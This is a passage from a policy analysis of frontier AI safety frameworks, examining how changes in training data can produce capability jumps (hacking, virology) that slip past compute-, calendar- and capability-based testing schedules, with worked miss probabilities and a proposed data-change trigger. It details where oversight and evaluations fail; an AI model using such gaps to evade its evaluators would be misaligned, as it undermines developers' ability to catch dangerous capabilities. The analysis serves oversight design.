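Moonshot, a Chinese company that releases open-weight models, provided a comparison at a far larger scale in October 2026. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as a version of Kimi K3, which has nearly 3 trillion parameters, that received substantially more post-training compute. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that before releasing the model, Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from the training text and reinforcement-learning tasks but kept general coding. The company also had a similar version trained without those removals.

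On Moonshot's in-house test of exploiting real software flaws, Kimi K3 solved 33.3% of the tasks, the released K3.1 Pro solved 81%, and the version with the security material solved 90.5% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*).

The unfiltered version gained 57.2 points over K3, and the filtered one gained 47.7, or 83% as much. Percentage points understate the effect of removing the security material, because scores have little room to rise near 100%. The odds of success (the ratio of successes to failures) rose about 19-fold with the material and 8.5-fold without it. Measured in log odds, the filtered version's gain was 73% as large. By either calculation, most of the improvement did not require the material that Moonshot took out. Removing it still doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%.

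Independent scores suggest where the rest came from. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) compares K3 with the released model on tests run by Artificial Analysis, a company that evaluates AI models. The last column is calculated from the rounded scores.

| Test | Kimi K3 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Growth in odds of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym-E2E-AA (software security) | 58% | 95% | 14x |
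| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (extended coding tasks) | 13% | 67% | 14x |
| AutomationBench-AA (business software) | 58% | 73% | 2.0x |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 47% | 52% | 1.2x |
| CritPt (physics) | 23% | 25% | 1.1x |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 59% | 61% | 1.1x |

The security score rose as much as the score on extended coding, although Moonshot had removed security material and kept coding tasks. Scores on tests that depend more on scientific knowledge barely changed. One would expect this if hacking draws mainly on general abilities, such as reading unfamiliar code, running tools, and noticing that an attempt has failed and trying something else.

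Data may still explain much of the growth in hacking ability, because Moonshot's comparison separates material labeled as security-related from everything else, which includes a great deal of new training data. The company ran reinforcement learning across hundreds of domains, and debugging ordinary software is also practice at finding flaws in it. In *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, a summary of Moonshot's announcement, Maier (2026) attributes the growth to security content mixed into general mid-training data and to security tasks within the reinforcement learning. If so, the unfiltered version learned to hack largely as a by-product of broad training.

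Removing one source of data also measures only what that source adds to the others. Security exercises and general coding tasks probably teach some of the same skills, so a model trained with the exercises but without the coding tasks might also have kept much of the gain. And the new model started from K3, so it presumably kept whatever K3 had learned about security in pretraining. The finding that removing the obvious data left a model that was very good at hacking still holds, but these overlaps make the 9.5-point difference closer to a minimum for what security data can contribute than to an estimate of it.

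K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, was already capable enough to worry governments. TechInformed reported that when UK and US agencies tested K3 in a simulated network attack, it got through 17 steps on average, compared with 11 for the strongest open-weight model of June 2026. The agencies judged it capable of attacking small, weakly defended company systems once it had initial access. K3.1 Pro is much better than K3 at exploiting software flaws, even though security data was filtered out of its training. The filtering therefore slowed the rise in capability but did not keep the model below K3's level.

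K3 came out in July, so the two releases were only about three months apart. If the extra post-training used less compute than K3's original training, a plain FLOP count would have grown by less than 2x and triggered none of the three original schedules. A performance-based measure would have been more likely to trigger one, because Artificial Analysis's general index rose from 44 to 55, and scores on any set of tests that included extended coding would have risen sharply.

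### Knowledge-heavy and skill-heavy capabilities

These experiments suggest that some dangerous capabilities are knowledge-heavy and others are skill-heavy, which matters for when to test. Knowledge-heavy capabilities depend on facts found in a small share of documents, and a model that was not trained on those documents does poorly however well it reasons. Skill-heavy capabilities depend on abilities that a model can acquire from many kinds of practice. Much of biology seems to be knowledge-heavy, and much of hacking seems to be skill-heavy.

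Capabilities that depend mostly on skill can still jump when data changes. In the Olmo 3 experiments discussed earlier, a new mixture late in training improved mathematics and code far more than scientific knowledge. Data that makes a model better at hacking usually also makes it better at programming, so a developer that tracks programming will notice the change. Text on an obscure family of biological viruses, however, may not improve anything that a general measure includes.

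O'Brien and colleagues draw a related but different distinction. They speculate that filtering training data works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small subset of documents, but fails for broad tendencies such as toxicity or a willingness to comply with harmful requests. Other groups had removed toxic text from training data and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to manipulate into bad behavior. Hacking skill isn't a tendency, but it also comes from more than a small set of documents, which is the property that would make filtering ineffective. It is therefore reasonable to extend the hypothesis to skills, though O'Brien and colleagues' experiments did not test this.

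The evidence that training on a dangerous subject adds knowledge of it is fairly good. In controlled experiments, different teams found effects in the same direction, ranging from a third of the margin over chance to nearly all of it. Gu and colleagues' account of how models learn facts explains why. The main weakness is scale. The largest model of known size had 6.9 billion parameters, and O'Brien and colleagues list the effect of scale as a question for future work.

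The evidence on skills is much weaker. It consists of one company's comparison of two versions of one model and a pattern in public test scores that could have other explanations. That model was hundreds of times larger than those in the biology experiments, and Moonshot filtered only the data added to an existing model, whereas the other teams filtered all the training data from the start. WMDP, which tests recall of isolated facts, is the kind of test most likely to show dependence on particular documents, while Moonshot's test requires a working exploit. A fairer comparison would remove security text from one model's training data from the start, remove biology text from an otherwise identical model's, and test both models on recall and on complete tasks.

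Most real threats would take both general skill and specialist knowledge. An attack on an industrial plant takes general hacking skill, but it may also take knowledge of a control system that few people have written about. Making a pathogen takes specific facts as well as the ability to plan and work out why an experiment failed. A specialist dataset that made little difference to a weak model could make a stronger one dangerous, because the stronger model has the skills to use it.

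## How large a jump a testing schedule can absorb

A jump caused by training data gets past a testing schedule only if it carries a model over a capability threshold before the next round of tests. If the model is still far below the threshold, the next round simply finds it closer than expected. A short calculation gives the size of jump that a schedule can absorb. It uses three numbers:

- *k* is the testing interval, the factor by which effective compute grows between rounds.
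- *b* is the safety buffer. The alarm sounds once a model would need less than *b* times its current effective compute to reach the threshold.
- *J* is the uncounted gain from a data change, meaning the improvement in one capability beyond what the growth in effective compute reflects, expressed as a multiple of compute.

*J* counts only the part of a capability jump that the company's general measure misses. Mid-training gave the 7B Olmo 3 model a gain of about 8x in mathematics but only 3.3x on average, so for a company tracking the average, *J* was about 2.4 for mathematics. For multiple-choice science, where the gain was 1.8x, *J* was below 1 because effective compute rose faster than the capability did. In the earlier virology illustration, the gain is 11x in virology and 1.14x in the aggregate, so *J* is more than 9.

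### Interval, buffer and jump

Suppose a round of tests raises no alarm. The model then needs at least *b* times its current effective compute to reach the threshold. By the next round, counted growth has narrowed that gap by a factor of *k*, and the data change has narrowed it by a factor of *J*. The model can have crossed the threshold unseen only if

k·J > b

so the schedule is certain to absorb any jump up to b/k. With the 4x interval and 6x buffer in Anthropic's first policy, this slack is 1.5x. Google's first framework set both numbers at 6x and had no slack, so any uncounted gain could have carried a model over. Testing every 2x with a 6x buffer would leave 3x.

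A jump larger than the slack makes a miss possible but not certain. Let *D* be the factor by which the model fell short of the threshold at the last silent test. If the next test would have raised the alarm even without the data change, *D* was somewhere between b and k·b. The company does not know where, so it is reasonable to treat every position in that range as equally likely on a logarithmic scale. The model crosses unseen if *D* is less than k·J, and the probability of this is

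ln(k·J/b) / ln k

with negative results counted as 0 and results above 1 counted as 1. Under Anthropic's first policy, *D* would lie between 6 and 24. A jump with *J* = 3 carries the model over if *D* is below 12, which is halfway along the range on a log scale, so the chance of a miss is 50%.

| Schedule | Slack | Miss if J = 2 | J = 3 | J = 4 | J = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every 4x, 6x buffer (Anthropic, 2023) | 1.5x | 21% | 50% | 71% | 100% |
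| Every 6x, 6x buffer (Google DeepMind, 2024) | None | 39% | 61% | 77% | 100% |
| Every 2x, 6x buffer (hypothetical) | 3x | 0% | 0% | 42% | 100% |

These percentages apply to a jump in the last interval before the alarm, which is the worst time for one. Comparing the rows is also slightly misleading, because a 2x interval covers less growth than a 6x one. If a jump with *J* = 3 came at a random point in a hundredfold climb toward the alarm, the chance of a miss would be zero with the 2x interval, 15% with the 4x and 24% with the 6x.

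All three schedules fail completely at *J* = 6, because a jump as large as the buffer can take a model from outside the buffer to the threshold in one step. Testing more often doesn't help with jumps of this size unless a test falls between the data change and the model's use. Larger jumps can also cause a miss in the interval before the last. With the virology figures, the 4x schedule would have about a one in three chance of missing a crossing in that interval.

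Small data changes can also add up. Two changes worth 1.25x each multiply to 1.56x, which is more than the slack in Anthropic's first policy, although either one alone would have fit within it. The total resets after each round of testing, because the tests measure the capability directly.

A new data mixture might also make a capability climb more steeply, as Mayilvahanan and colleagues found when they trained small models on educational web pages. If the capability climbs *s* times as fast on a log scale, multiplying effective compute by *k* raises it as much as multiplying by k^s did before, so *J* is k^(s−1). With a 4x interval and a 6x buffer, a slope only 1.3 times as steep would use up the slack.

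### From compute to months

How much time a schedule gives a company depends on the growth rate. The examples here use the 9x and 81x a year in Anthropic's 2026 policy, neither of which is a measurement. At a growth rate of a factor of *g* a year, growth by a factor of *x* takes 12·ln x / ln g months.

| Growth in effective compute | At 9x a year | At 81x a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5x | 2.2 months | 1.1 months |
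| 2x | 3.8 months | 1.9 months |
| 4x | 7.6 months | 3.8 months |
| 6x | 9.8 months | 4.9 months |

A buffer should also leave time to prepare. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes buffers as a way to give a developer enough time to get safeguards ready before a model reaches the threshold. At 9x a year, a 6x buffer gives nearly ten months of notice only if a test catches the model just as it enters the buffer. A model that was just outside the buffer at one test could be within 1.5x of the threshold at the next, which leaves about two months, or one month at 81x a year. This is the worst case without any data jump.

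If a jump causes a miss, the company finds out at the next round of tests. Under the 4x schedule with *J* = 3, the model can cross the threshold at most a factor of 2 in effective compute before that round. If effective compute grows 9x a year, the company could train or use a dangerous model for up to 3.8 months without knowing it.

At steady growth of 9x a year, Anthropic's calendar clauses, set first at three months and later at six, would have required tests before the 4x mark did. Post-training makes the difference between the two intervals larger. If it adds 3x a year, as Anthropic informally estimated in 2024, a capability would grow by 2.3x between rounds three months apart and by 5.2x between rounds six months apart. A 6x buffer would then leave room for a data jump of 2.6x with the three-month interval and less than 1.2x with the six-month one. The calendar clause, which Anthropic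 wrote to account for fine-tuning, would therefore also have provided much of the protection against data changes, and the change to six months would have removed most of that protection.

### Testing takes time

The calculation so far leaves out the time a test takes. In its 2024 policy, Anthropic wanted to finish testing and decide what to do within about a month of a model reaching the 4x mark. If training continues during that month, effective compute grows by another 1.2x at a rate of 9x a year, or 1.44x at 81x a year. This reduces the 1.5x slack to 1.25x at the slower rate and 1.04x at the faster one. For a jump with *J* = 3, the chance that the model crosses the threshold before the results arrive rises from 50% to 63% or 76%, respectively.

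With a 6x interval and a 6x buffer, a month of training during tests could carry a model over the threshold without any change in the data. The chance of this happening in the last interval would be about 10% if effective compute grew 9x a year and 20% if it grew 81x. Google's framework did not commit the company to training during tests. Pausing would avoid the problem but leave expensive hardware idle.

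Annual averages also understate how fast effective compute can grow within a single training run. Suppose a new model will use ten times the effective compute of the last one, added at a steady rate over 90 days. It passes the 4x mark on day 36. If testers start testing then and take 30 days, they finish on day 66, when the model is at 7.3x. If the last model had only just avoided the alarm, it would have been slightly more than 6x short of the threshold, so the new model would have crossed the threshold on about day 54, 18 days after testing began.

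Weak elicitation uses up the buffer just as a jump does. If the testers' prompting and tools bring out only what a model with two-thirds of the effective compute could do, the model is 1.5 times closer to the threshold than it appears, which leaves no slack in Anthropic's first policy. That shortfall is modest compared with the gains Davidson and colleagues found, where most of the post-training techniques they examined were worth more than a 5x increase in compute. An Anthropic employee who had worked on the 2024 revision acknowledged in an online discussion that earlier tests had involved significant under-elicitation, but said the models were far enough from the thresholds that better elicitation was unlikely to have carried them across. That was a good reason not to worry about those models, but it would not apply to a model near the edge of the buffer.

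Measurement error also reduces the slack. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a commentary on the 2024 revision, points out that developers infer effective compute from benchmarks, which gives noisy estimates. If a company thinks a model has reached 4x when it is at 5x, the slack falls from 1.5x to 1.2x. A wrong scaling exponent does less harm if the company uses the same exponent for the interval and the buffer, because the error changes both in the same direction.

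### When the tests themselves fail

An alarm may also fail to sound when it should. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) models this possibility mathematically. The model places every danger on a single scale and describes a set of tests by its sensitivity at each level, r(*y*). A more sensitive set is more likely to show that a system has reached level *y*. The evaluators' estimate of a system's danger, ŷ, is the highest level at which any test detects a danger. The model assumes no false positives, so a test for a level the system has not reached always comes back negative.

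If the system's true level is *y*, the probability that the estimate is no higher than ŷ is

F(ŷ) = exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from ŷ to y

Replacing ŷ with the threshold in the same expression gives the probability that the tests have failed to detect that a system crossed the threshold. This probability falls as the system moves further past the threshold, because more tests apply to it, but it falls slowly where the tests are insensitive.

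Bova and colleagues use two measures of how well testing works. Bias is the average difference between the estimated and the true level of danger. Without false positives, the estimate is never too high, and with constant sensitivity *r* the average shortfall settles at about 1/*r*. Detection lag is the amount of AI progress between a system crossing the threshold and the tests first detecting it. The average lag includes only crossings that the tests eventually detect, so the chance of missing one altogether is a separate figure.

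Their main example has a threshold at 5 on a scale from 0 to 10, with danger rising by one unit per time step. They compare two sets of tests, one four times as sensitive as the other.

| Tests | Average lag, more sensitive | Never detected | Average lag, less sensitive | Never detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally sensitive at every level | 0.5 | Almost 0% | 1.5 | Just under 10% |
| Sensitivity drops to 0.1 above level 6 | Just under 0.5 | About 10% | 1.27 | 40% |

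With the less sensitive tests, the average lag falls from 1.5 to 1.27 when sensitivity drops above level 6, because many crossings that would have been detected late now go undetected and drop out of the average. When Bova and colleagues moved the threshold above the point where sensitivity drops, the chance of never detecting the crossing exceeded 80% for both sets.

The published simulations do not include a jump caused by data, but the same formula can be used for one. Below level 6, the reported figures imply a sensitivity of 2 for the stronger tests and 0.5 for the weaker ones. Suppose sensitivity falls to 0.1 above level 6, and a data change takes a system from level 4 to level 7 between two rounds. The next round would detect the crossing 88% of the time with the stronger tests and 45% of the time with the weaker ones.

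The formula also shows that less sensitive tests need a wider buffer. If the buffer is one unit wide, a system rising through it reaches the threshold without setting off the alarm 14% of the time when the tests have a sensitivity of 2, and 61% of the time when they have a sensitivity of 0.5. The less sensitive tests would need a buffer four units wide to bring their figure down to 14%.

Bova and colleagues argue for dividing a testing budget between dangers close to those current systems pose and more severe ones. If evaluators concentrate on the current frontier, their estimates fall further behind as systems improve, but focusing on a distant threshold may keep them from noticing that systems are approaching it. In a simulation where competition leads developers to spend less on new tests, the estimates stay accurate while the early tests still apply, then worsen abruptly just past the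 threshold. Evaluators would get no warning of this from the accuracy of past estimates, and a data jump could bring a system to that point sooner than planned.

The probabilities are only illustrative. Bova and colleagues examined published evaluations by the testing groups Apollo Research and METR and concluded that real sensitivities were hard to infer from them. A single scale of danger also fits poorly when a data change improves one hazardous skill and leaves others alone, so evaluators would have to apply the formula to each skill separately. The result about gaps does not depend on the numbers chosen. If a jump takes a system to a level with few good tests, running the same tests more often will do little to reveal it.

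### Why Anthropic dropped the 6x buffer

Anthropic removed the 6x figure from its policy in October 2024 and kept the 4x interval. It said the science of evaluations was "not currently mature enough" to predict confidently how large a buffer should be, though it hoped such predictions would eventually be possible. It had also found that specific methods could become outdated as research advanced. The same revision removed a rule that set aside 1% of compute for elicitation.

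Instead of relying on a fixed buffer, the company would have to argue after each full round of tests that the model was unlikely to reach a threshold "absent surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements". It would also informally forecast how much further training and better elicitation might raise the test results before the next round. If it could not make that argument, it would treat the model as having crossed the threshold. The executive in charge of the policy could limit further training of a model just short of the threshold to less than the usual 4x until stronger safeguards were in place.

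Anthropic's reason is sound, because researchers struggle to predict even ordinary benchmark scores. Unlike a fixed number, a forecast can also account for the next model's training data. If forecasters know that the data will include a large new biology collection, they can allow for a larger *J* in biology without changing it for other domains. However, the policy did not tell them to consider planned data changes, and a forecast made before anyone had chosen the new data could not account for it.

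Without a figure for the buffer, outsiders could no longer calculate the slack or check whether the company had kept to it. A critic from SaferAI, quoted in the discussion of *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, objected that the revision replaced precise definitions with vague ones and asked the public to trust the company's judgment. The commentary's author replied that the old definitions had not been very precise either. That is fair about the buffer, since Anthropic admitted that it had not designed all its tests to establish the 6x margin, but the number had at least let outsiders ask whether the margin was real.

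Google DeepMind also removed the numbers from its framework. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a later version still refers to a safety buffer and allows more frequent tests if progress makes the buffer inadequate, but it does not specify how large the buffer is or what determines how often tests take place.

### What a wider buffer costs

The best argument for a wide buffer is that it works whatever the cause of a jump, so a company does not have to guess whether the next one will come from data, a new algorithm or better prompting. With a 4x interval, a company needs a 12x buffer to be certain of absorbing a jump with *J* = 3, or about 14x if testing takes a month at 9x growth a year. To absorb the jump in the virology illustration, it would need about 38x before any allowance for delay.

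The drawback of a wider buffer is that the alarm sounds earlier, usually when no jump is coming. If effective compute grows 9x a year, widening the buffer from 6x to 12x brings the alarm forward by 3.8 months, and widening it to 38x by about ten months. Under Anthropic's first policy, an early alarm could halt training, and the company treated a buffer wider than 6x as a fault to correct with new tests.

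A wider buffer also requires easier tests, because much weaker models have to trigger them. A test meant to trigger 38x below a biological threshold might have to use questions that many harmless models can answer. Its results would then do little to show which models were close to the threshold, and staff might learn to ignore them. Bova and colleagues list this as one way testing can fail, with people under a tight deadline dismissing an early warning as a false positive and putting their remaining effort into justifying the dismissal.

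Shortening the interval avoids these false alarms. Testing at every 2x increase in effective compute instead of every 4x doubles the slack, just as doubling the buffer does, but requires twice as many rounds of tests. The slack can never exceed the buffer, so a company with a 6x buffer cannot reliably absorb a jump larger than 6x however often it tests. More frequent rounds may also be more rushed, as Anthropic's were when it tested every three months. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* similarly warns that testing the final version of each model before release delays releases and encourages companies to rush the tests, though it would still prefer this to relying on a result up to six months old once models are close to being dangerous and progress is faster.

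A company could make false alarms less disruptive by responding less drastically to distant warnings than to near ones. Anthropic's first policy allowed testing in stages, with a simple multiple-choice test first and a thorough evaluation only if the model did well on it. The simple test could have a buffer of 40x and the thorough one a buffer of 6x. A model that did well on the simple test would not have to stop training. The company would test it more often, or limit how much its effective compute could grow before the next round. If the thorough evaluation put the model at least 6x short of the threshold and the company wanted to allow for a jump with *J* = 3, it would limit growth to 2x, including any growth while the tests ran. A false alarm would then lead to some extra testing instead of a halt, so the company could tolerate many more of them.

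## Triggers based on time, measured capability and changes in the data

Instead of effective compute, a developer can schedule tests by the calendar, by the model's measured capability or by what goes into its training. Anthropic's current rules, which took effect in July 2026, combine the calendar and measured capability. Google's rules, published in April 2026, and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) set no fixed dates. Under both, the companies assess models before major releases and after significant gains in capability. OpenAI's framework replaced the 2023 version, which contained the 2x rule.

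| Policy | What normally leads to an assessment | What leads to an extra one |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | A Risk Report, due every three to six months | Public release of a significantly more capable model, or an internal model with much greater risks from misalignment or automated research |
| Google, April 2026 | First release of a new frontier model outside the company | A later version with a material increase in capability |
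| OpenAI, April 2025 | Planned release of any frontier model | A much more capable agent, a significant change in how a model is deployed, or an unexpectedly large gain from an update |

None of these triggers uses a multiple of compute, and none explicitly names a change in training data. OpenAI dropped its 2x rule without listing the change among the twelve entries in the new framework's change log. The framework does say that advances in reasoning can unlock new capabilities with less training than before, which is a likely reason for dropping the rule.

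### Testing by the calendar

Under a calendar rule, a company tests on set dates regardless of what has happened in training, so it doesn't have to recognize in advance that a data change matters. The weakness is that the next test may come long after the change. If a change comes at a random point between tests, the average wait is about six weeks when tests are three months apart and three months when they are six months apart.

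Anthropic wrote in its change log that it lengthened the interval between evaluations from three months to six in October 2024 partly because the shorter interval had forced teams to put frequent evaluations ahead of more comprehensive testing and better methods. In *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, Zach Stein-Perlman writes that he would rather risk rushed tests than rely on old results once models are close to being dangerous.

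Whether frequent, rushed tests are better than less frequent, thorough ones depends on whether the rushed tests keep missing the same things. Suppose a model crosses a threshold just after a round of tests, and a thorough test would detect this 85% of the time but a rushed one only 60%. Thorough tests every six months give the company no chance of finding out before month six and an 85% chance then. Rushed tests every three months give it a 60% chance by month three and an 84% chance by month six, provided the two tests fail independently. The shorter interval looks better on those figures. But testers who leave out a technique for lack of time in one round will probably leave it out of the next, and if the second test misses whatever the first one missed, the chance by month six is still 60%.

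The policy that Anthropic introduced in February 2026, and had revised four times by July, sets dates for publishing reports rather than for testing. Each Risk Report covers all models publicly deployed as of a date no more than 30 days before publication, and includes capability evaluations. A model released just after that date could wait almost seven months for a report, because the current report may take up to a month to appear and the next one comes six months later. Anthropic also publishes system cards with new models, so test results usually appear much sooner, but the Risk Report schedule doesn't guarantee this.

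The policy's extra analyses partly close the gap. Anthropic will publish one when it publicly deploys a model that it considers significantly more capable than every model whose risks it has already publicly analyzed. A model that new data had improved broadly should qualify, but one that had improved greatly in virology and hardly at all elsewhere might not, because the policy does not define "significantly more capable" or apply the comparison to each subject separately.

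For a model in internal use, the company will publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that the model poses much greater risks from misalignment or automated research than those it has analyzed before. Greater risks from biological or chemical weapons don't trigger this requirement. This is understandable, since the public can't misuse a model it can't reach, but someone could still steal the model. Anthropic's August 2026 report includes a section on reviewing models before internal deployment, which is also in the part on misalignment.

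This omission matters more when a company holds its models back. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic has paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures can keep up. During such a pause, the company's newest models may never meet the condition of public deployment, while its researchers can keep changing the training data.

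A waiting period is another kind of calendar rule. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation that would include a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. Unlike a fixed interval between tests, the wait would come between a model's training and its most consequential internal use, when a test would do the most good. But it would apply only to a model that someone had already judged much stronger.

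### Testing when measured capability rises

Google's framework has the most detailed published procedure for deciding whether an updated model needs new tests. Google runs a full assessment of dangerous capabilities before it first releases a new frontier model, apart from some low-risk releases to small groups of trusted testers. After that, the procedure for later versions has three steps:

1. When a post-training run ends, staff compare checkpoints with the last one that had a full assessment. They consider the model's provenance, size, modality (whether it handles images or sound, for example) and scores on general benchmarks.
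2. If the model has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better, they ask whether this could undermine the company's reasons for considering its risks acceptable. They may run lighter versions of the dangerous-capability tests to help them decide.
3. If the answer is yes, the company runs another full assessment before releasing the new version.

This would probably catch a data change that improved a model broadly, but the first step could miss a narrow jump. Suppose a general benchmark has 500 questions, ten of them on virology, and new data raises the model's accuracy on those ten from 40% to 90%. The overall score rises by one percentage point. If the model answers about 70% of the questions correctly, the standard error of that score is about two points, so the improvement would look like noise. The lighter dangerous-capability tests would be much more likely to reveal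 it, but Google says only that it "may" run them.

Provenance could help if Google takes it to include the sources of the training data, because staff could then notice a large virology collection even when benchmark scores had barely changed. They would learn much less if it means only which earlier model a checkpoint came from. Google's glossary treats two versions as the same model if their base capabilities stem primarily from the same foundational training run. A company could therefore change the data mixture late in training and screen the result as an update, rather than treat it as a new model that requires a full assessment.

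The framework also allows for faster progress. If a model reaches an alert threshold, Google expects that a later model may reach the critical level before the next full assessment, and it prepares a response. It may test for dangerous capabilities more often, or move the alert threshold, if the safety buffer seems too small for the rate of progress. This helps when progress accelerates steadily, but a single sudden jump comes without warning, because the rate of progress looks normal until the jump has happened. In April, Google added a lower set of thresholds for biological and related weapons and for AI research and misalignment. If a model jumps past a lower threshold but stays below the critical one, the framework now requires a review of its risks, which the earlier version did not.

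OpenAI's scope is wider, covering any new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a capability threshold if an existing safeguards report doesn't already address the risks. That includes every frontier model OpenAI plans to release, and agents used only inside the company if they substantially extend what AI can do. It also includes changes such as letting customers fine-tune a model, which lets them add their own data.

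The clause that comes closest to addressing data-driven jumps applies to incremental updates, and to smaller models trained to imitate larger ones, if they show "unexpectedly significant increases in capability". As with OpenAI's 2023 promise, somebody has to detect the increase before the clause applies. According to a footnote in the framework, fine-tuned versions of a model that OpenAI has judged to be below its High threshold ordinarily need no additional safety measures unless there is reason to believe that capability has risen significantly. Fine-tuning on a large collection of virology papers ought to be such a reason, but the footnote gives no examples.

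OpenAI's framework does list filtering hazardous knowledge out of the training data as one safeguard against malicious users getting help. It doesn't connect filtering to the timing of tests. It ought to, because a company that relies on a filter to argue that a model is safe loses part of that argument when it loosens the filter.

Before deployment, OpenAI runs automated tests on every covered model as proxies for the dangerous capability. Each test has a preset score that indicates the model may have reached the threshold. OpenAI can follow these with slower "deep dives", such as expert red-teaming or laboratory studies. The automated tests suit frequent data changes because the company can repeat them easily, but the framework has no firm rule for when to run them during development. OpenAI will choose a checkpoint to test if its forecasts suggest that a model could pose a severe risk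 before release, and an internal committee settles unclear cases. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, ailabwatch called the new framework clearly better than the old one but underspecified. This criticism was mainly about safeguards, but it applies equally to the timing of tests.

### What happened with Astra

OpenAI's Astra model is an example of how a capability trigger can work in practice. In early August 2026, several days of internal evaluations showed significant advances in programming and hacking. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on August 7 that the company could not rule out that the unreleased model had reached Critical, the highest level in its framework. OpenAI had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, one level lower.

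Further tests confirmed the result. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the training data might have contained some of the answers, so it built a new test from 20 more recently disclosed serious flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol on that test as well, and it found and used two unreported flaws while taking it.

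The tests identified the capability before release, but only when the model was already at or near the threshold, so OpenAI had to strengthen its controls in a hurry. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet the new security requirements. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) adds that the company did not require monitoring of all Astra's tool use until after the August 7 finding. Before that, it had required monitoring for reinforcement learning and evaluations, but not for every other use. An earlier warning would have let OpenAI make these changes while the model was less capable.

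OpenAI's accounts do not separate the effect of training data from the effects of compute and algorithms, so Astra is not a confirmed data-driven jump. Data can still distort a capability trigger in both directions. Test answers in the training data raise scores without a real gain in capability, and a real gain can go unnoticed when the tests cover the wrong subjects. A company that knew what was in its training data could tell which of its tests were still reliable.

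In the same August announcement, OpenAI said it would revise its framework. A data trigger could already fit into another OpenAI document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet European and Californian rules. It commits OpenAI to recording why it considers a model's risks acceptable and the foreseeable conditions under which that justification might fail. One such condition could be adding a large amount of text on pathogens to the training data.

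### Europe's trigger points

The European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for a similar record from the companies that sign it. The code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Its chapter on safety and security also requires lighter evaluations, such as automated tests, at "trigger points" between full risk assessments, and a closer look if the results warrant one.

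Each company chooses its own trigger points and has to describe and justify them. The code suggests basing them on time, training compute, stages of development, user access, inference compute (the computing power a model uses while answering) or affordances (the tools and access a model has). These are only examples, so a company could add data to the list. It could also treat the start and end of mid-training as stages of development, and so test the model before and after a major change in the data mixture.

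The code also requires companies to update their report on a model if its capabilities change materially, for instance through further post-training. For their most capable models, an update is generally due at least every six months. Like Anthropic's policy, these rules combine dates with capability changes, and they leave a similar gap because a company may have no reason to suspect a narrow change until it tests for it. The code also gives companies flexibility in choosing trigger points. A company could commit to a precise limit on new hazardous data, or it could choose something much looser and try to persuade the EU's AI Office that this was enough.

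### Rules that already depend on data

Some laws and proposals already treat training data as a sign of danger, but mostly to decide which models need attention, not when to retest them.

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has high-impact capabilities, which bring stricter duties. The European Commission can also designate other models for these duties, and the criteria in Annex XIII include the quality or size of the dataset. The Commission could therefore give some weight to the training data even if the compute was modest. However, the annex's example of a measure for the dataset is the number of tokens, which wouldn't show what the data was about.

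President Biden's executive order on AI, issued in October 2023 and revoked in January 2025, went further by setting a separate compute threshold for one kind of training data. It required companies to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but for models trained primarily on biological sequence data, such as genomes, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. The threshold was lower for these models because a specialized model could be dangerous at a scale where a general one would not be.

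The word "primarily" limited its use for general models. If biological sequences made up 0.1% of the training data of a model at the 10^26 threshold, the developer would use about 10^23 operations to train on them, which equals the order's threshold for a specialized model. At 1%, the figure would be ten times higher, but the model would still not be trained primarily on biological sequences. The order also counted sequences but not papers or laboratory manuals, which probably matter more to a model that gives advice in words.

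METR's template policy for developers whose models are below the frontier has them check that their models have not had special training on biological data. This check makes sense because these developers can often argue that a model is safe by pointing to stronger models that others have already tested. That argument assumes the weaker model is weaker at everything, which special training could make false. The same reasoning applies within a company, where staff may assume that a new version is no more dangerous than the one they tested last month.

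Biosecurity researchers have also proposed grading biological data by hazard. In one proposal, published in *Science* in 2026, the grades are called Biosecurity Data Levels, after laboratory safety levels. Most data would remain open, with tighter controls on data that could teach a model how to make a pathogen more dangerous, for example by making it spread more easily. The grades are meant to control who can obtain the data, but a developer that graded its own collections could also use them to decide which additions call for a new test.

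### How a trigger for a general model could work

A developer of general models could combine these ideas into a rule that requires a test when training data in a hazardous area changes. Parts of the design below come from METR's check and the grading proposals. The rest, including all the numbers, is illustrative and does not come from the Anthropic, Google or OpenAI policies.

The developer would start by logging, for each phase of training, where the text came from, how much there was, how many times the model would see it and which filters staff had applied. Anthropic already plans to keep broader logs once AI can automate AI research. These would cover all critical development activities, and Anthropic intends to use AI to search them for problems, including training data that conflicts with its published principles for its models.

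Next, the developer would estimate how much of each phase's text belonged to each hazardous domain. The domains would need to be narrow, such as "methods for growing dangerous viruses" or "attacks on industrial control systems", because "biology" covers too much harmless material to show a relevant change.

It would then calculate two ratios for each domain:

- Added exposure is the number of tokens on the domain since the last test, divided by the number up to that test.
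- Concentration is the domain's share of the current phase, divided by its share of all training up to the last test.

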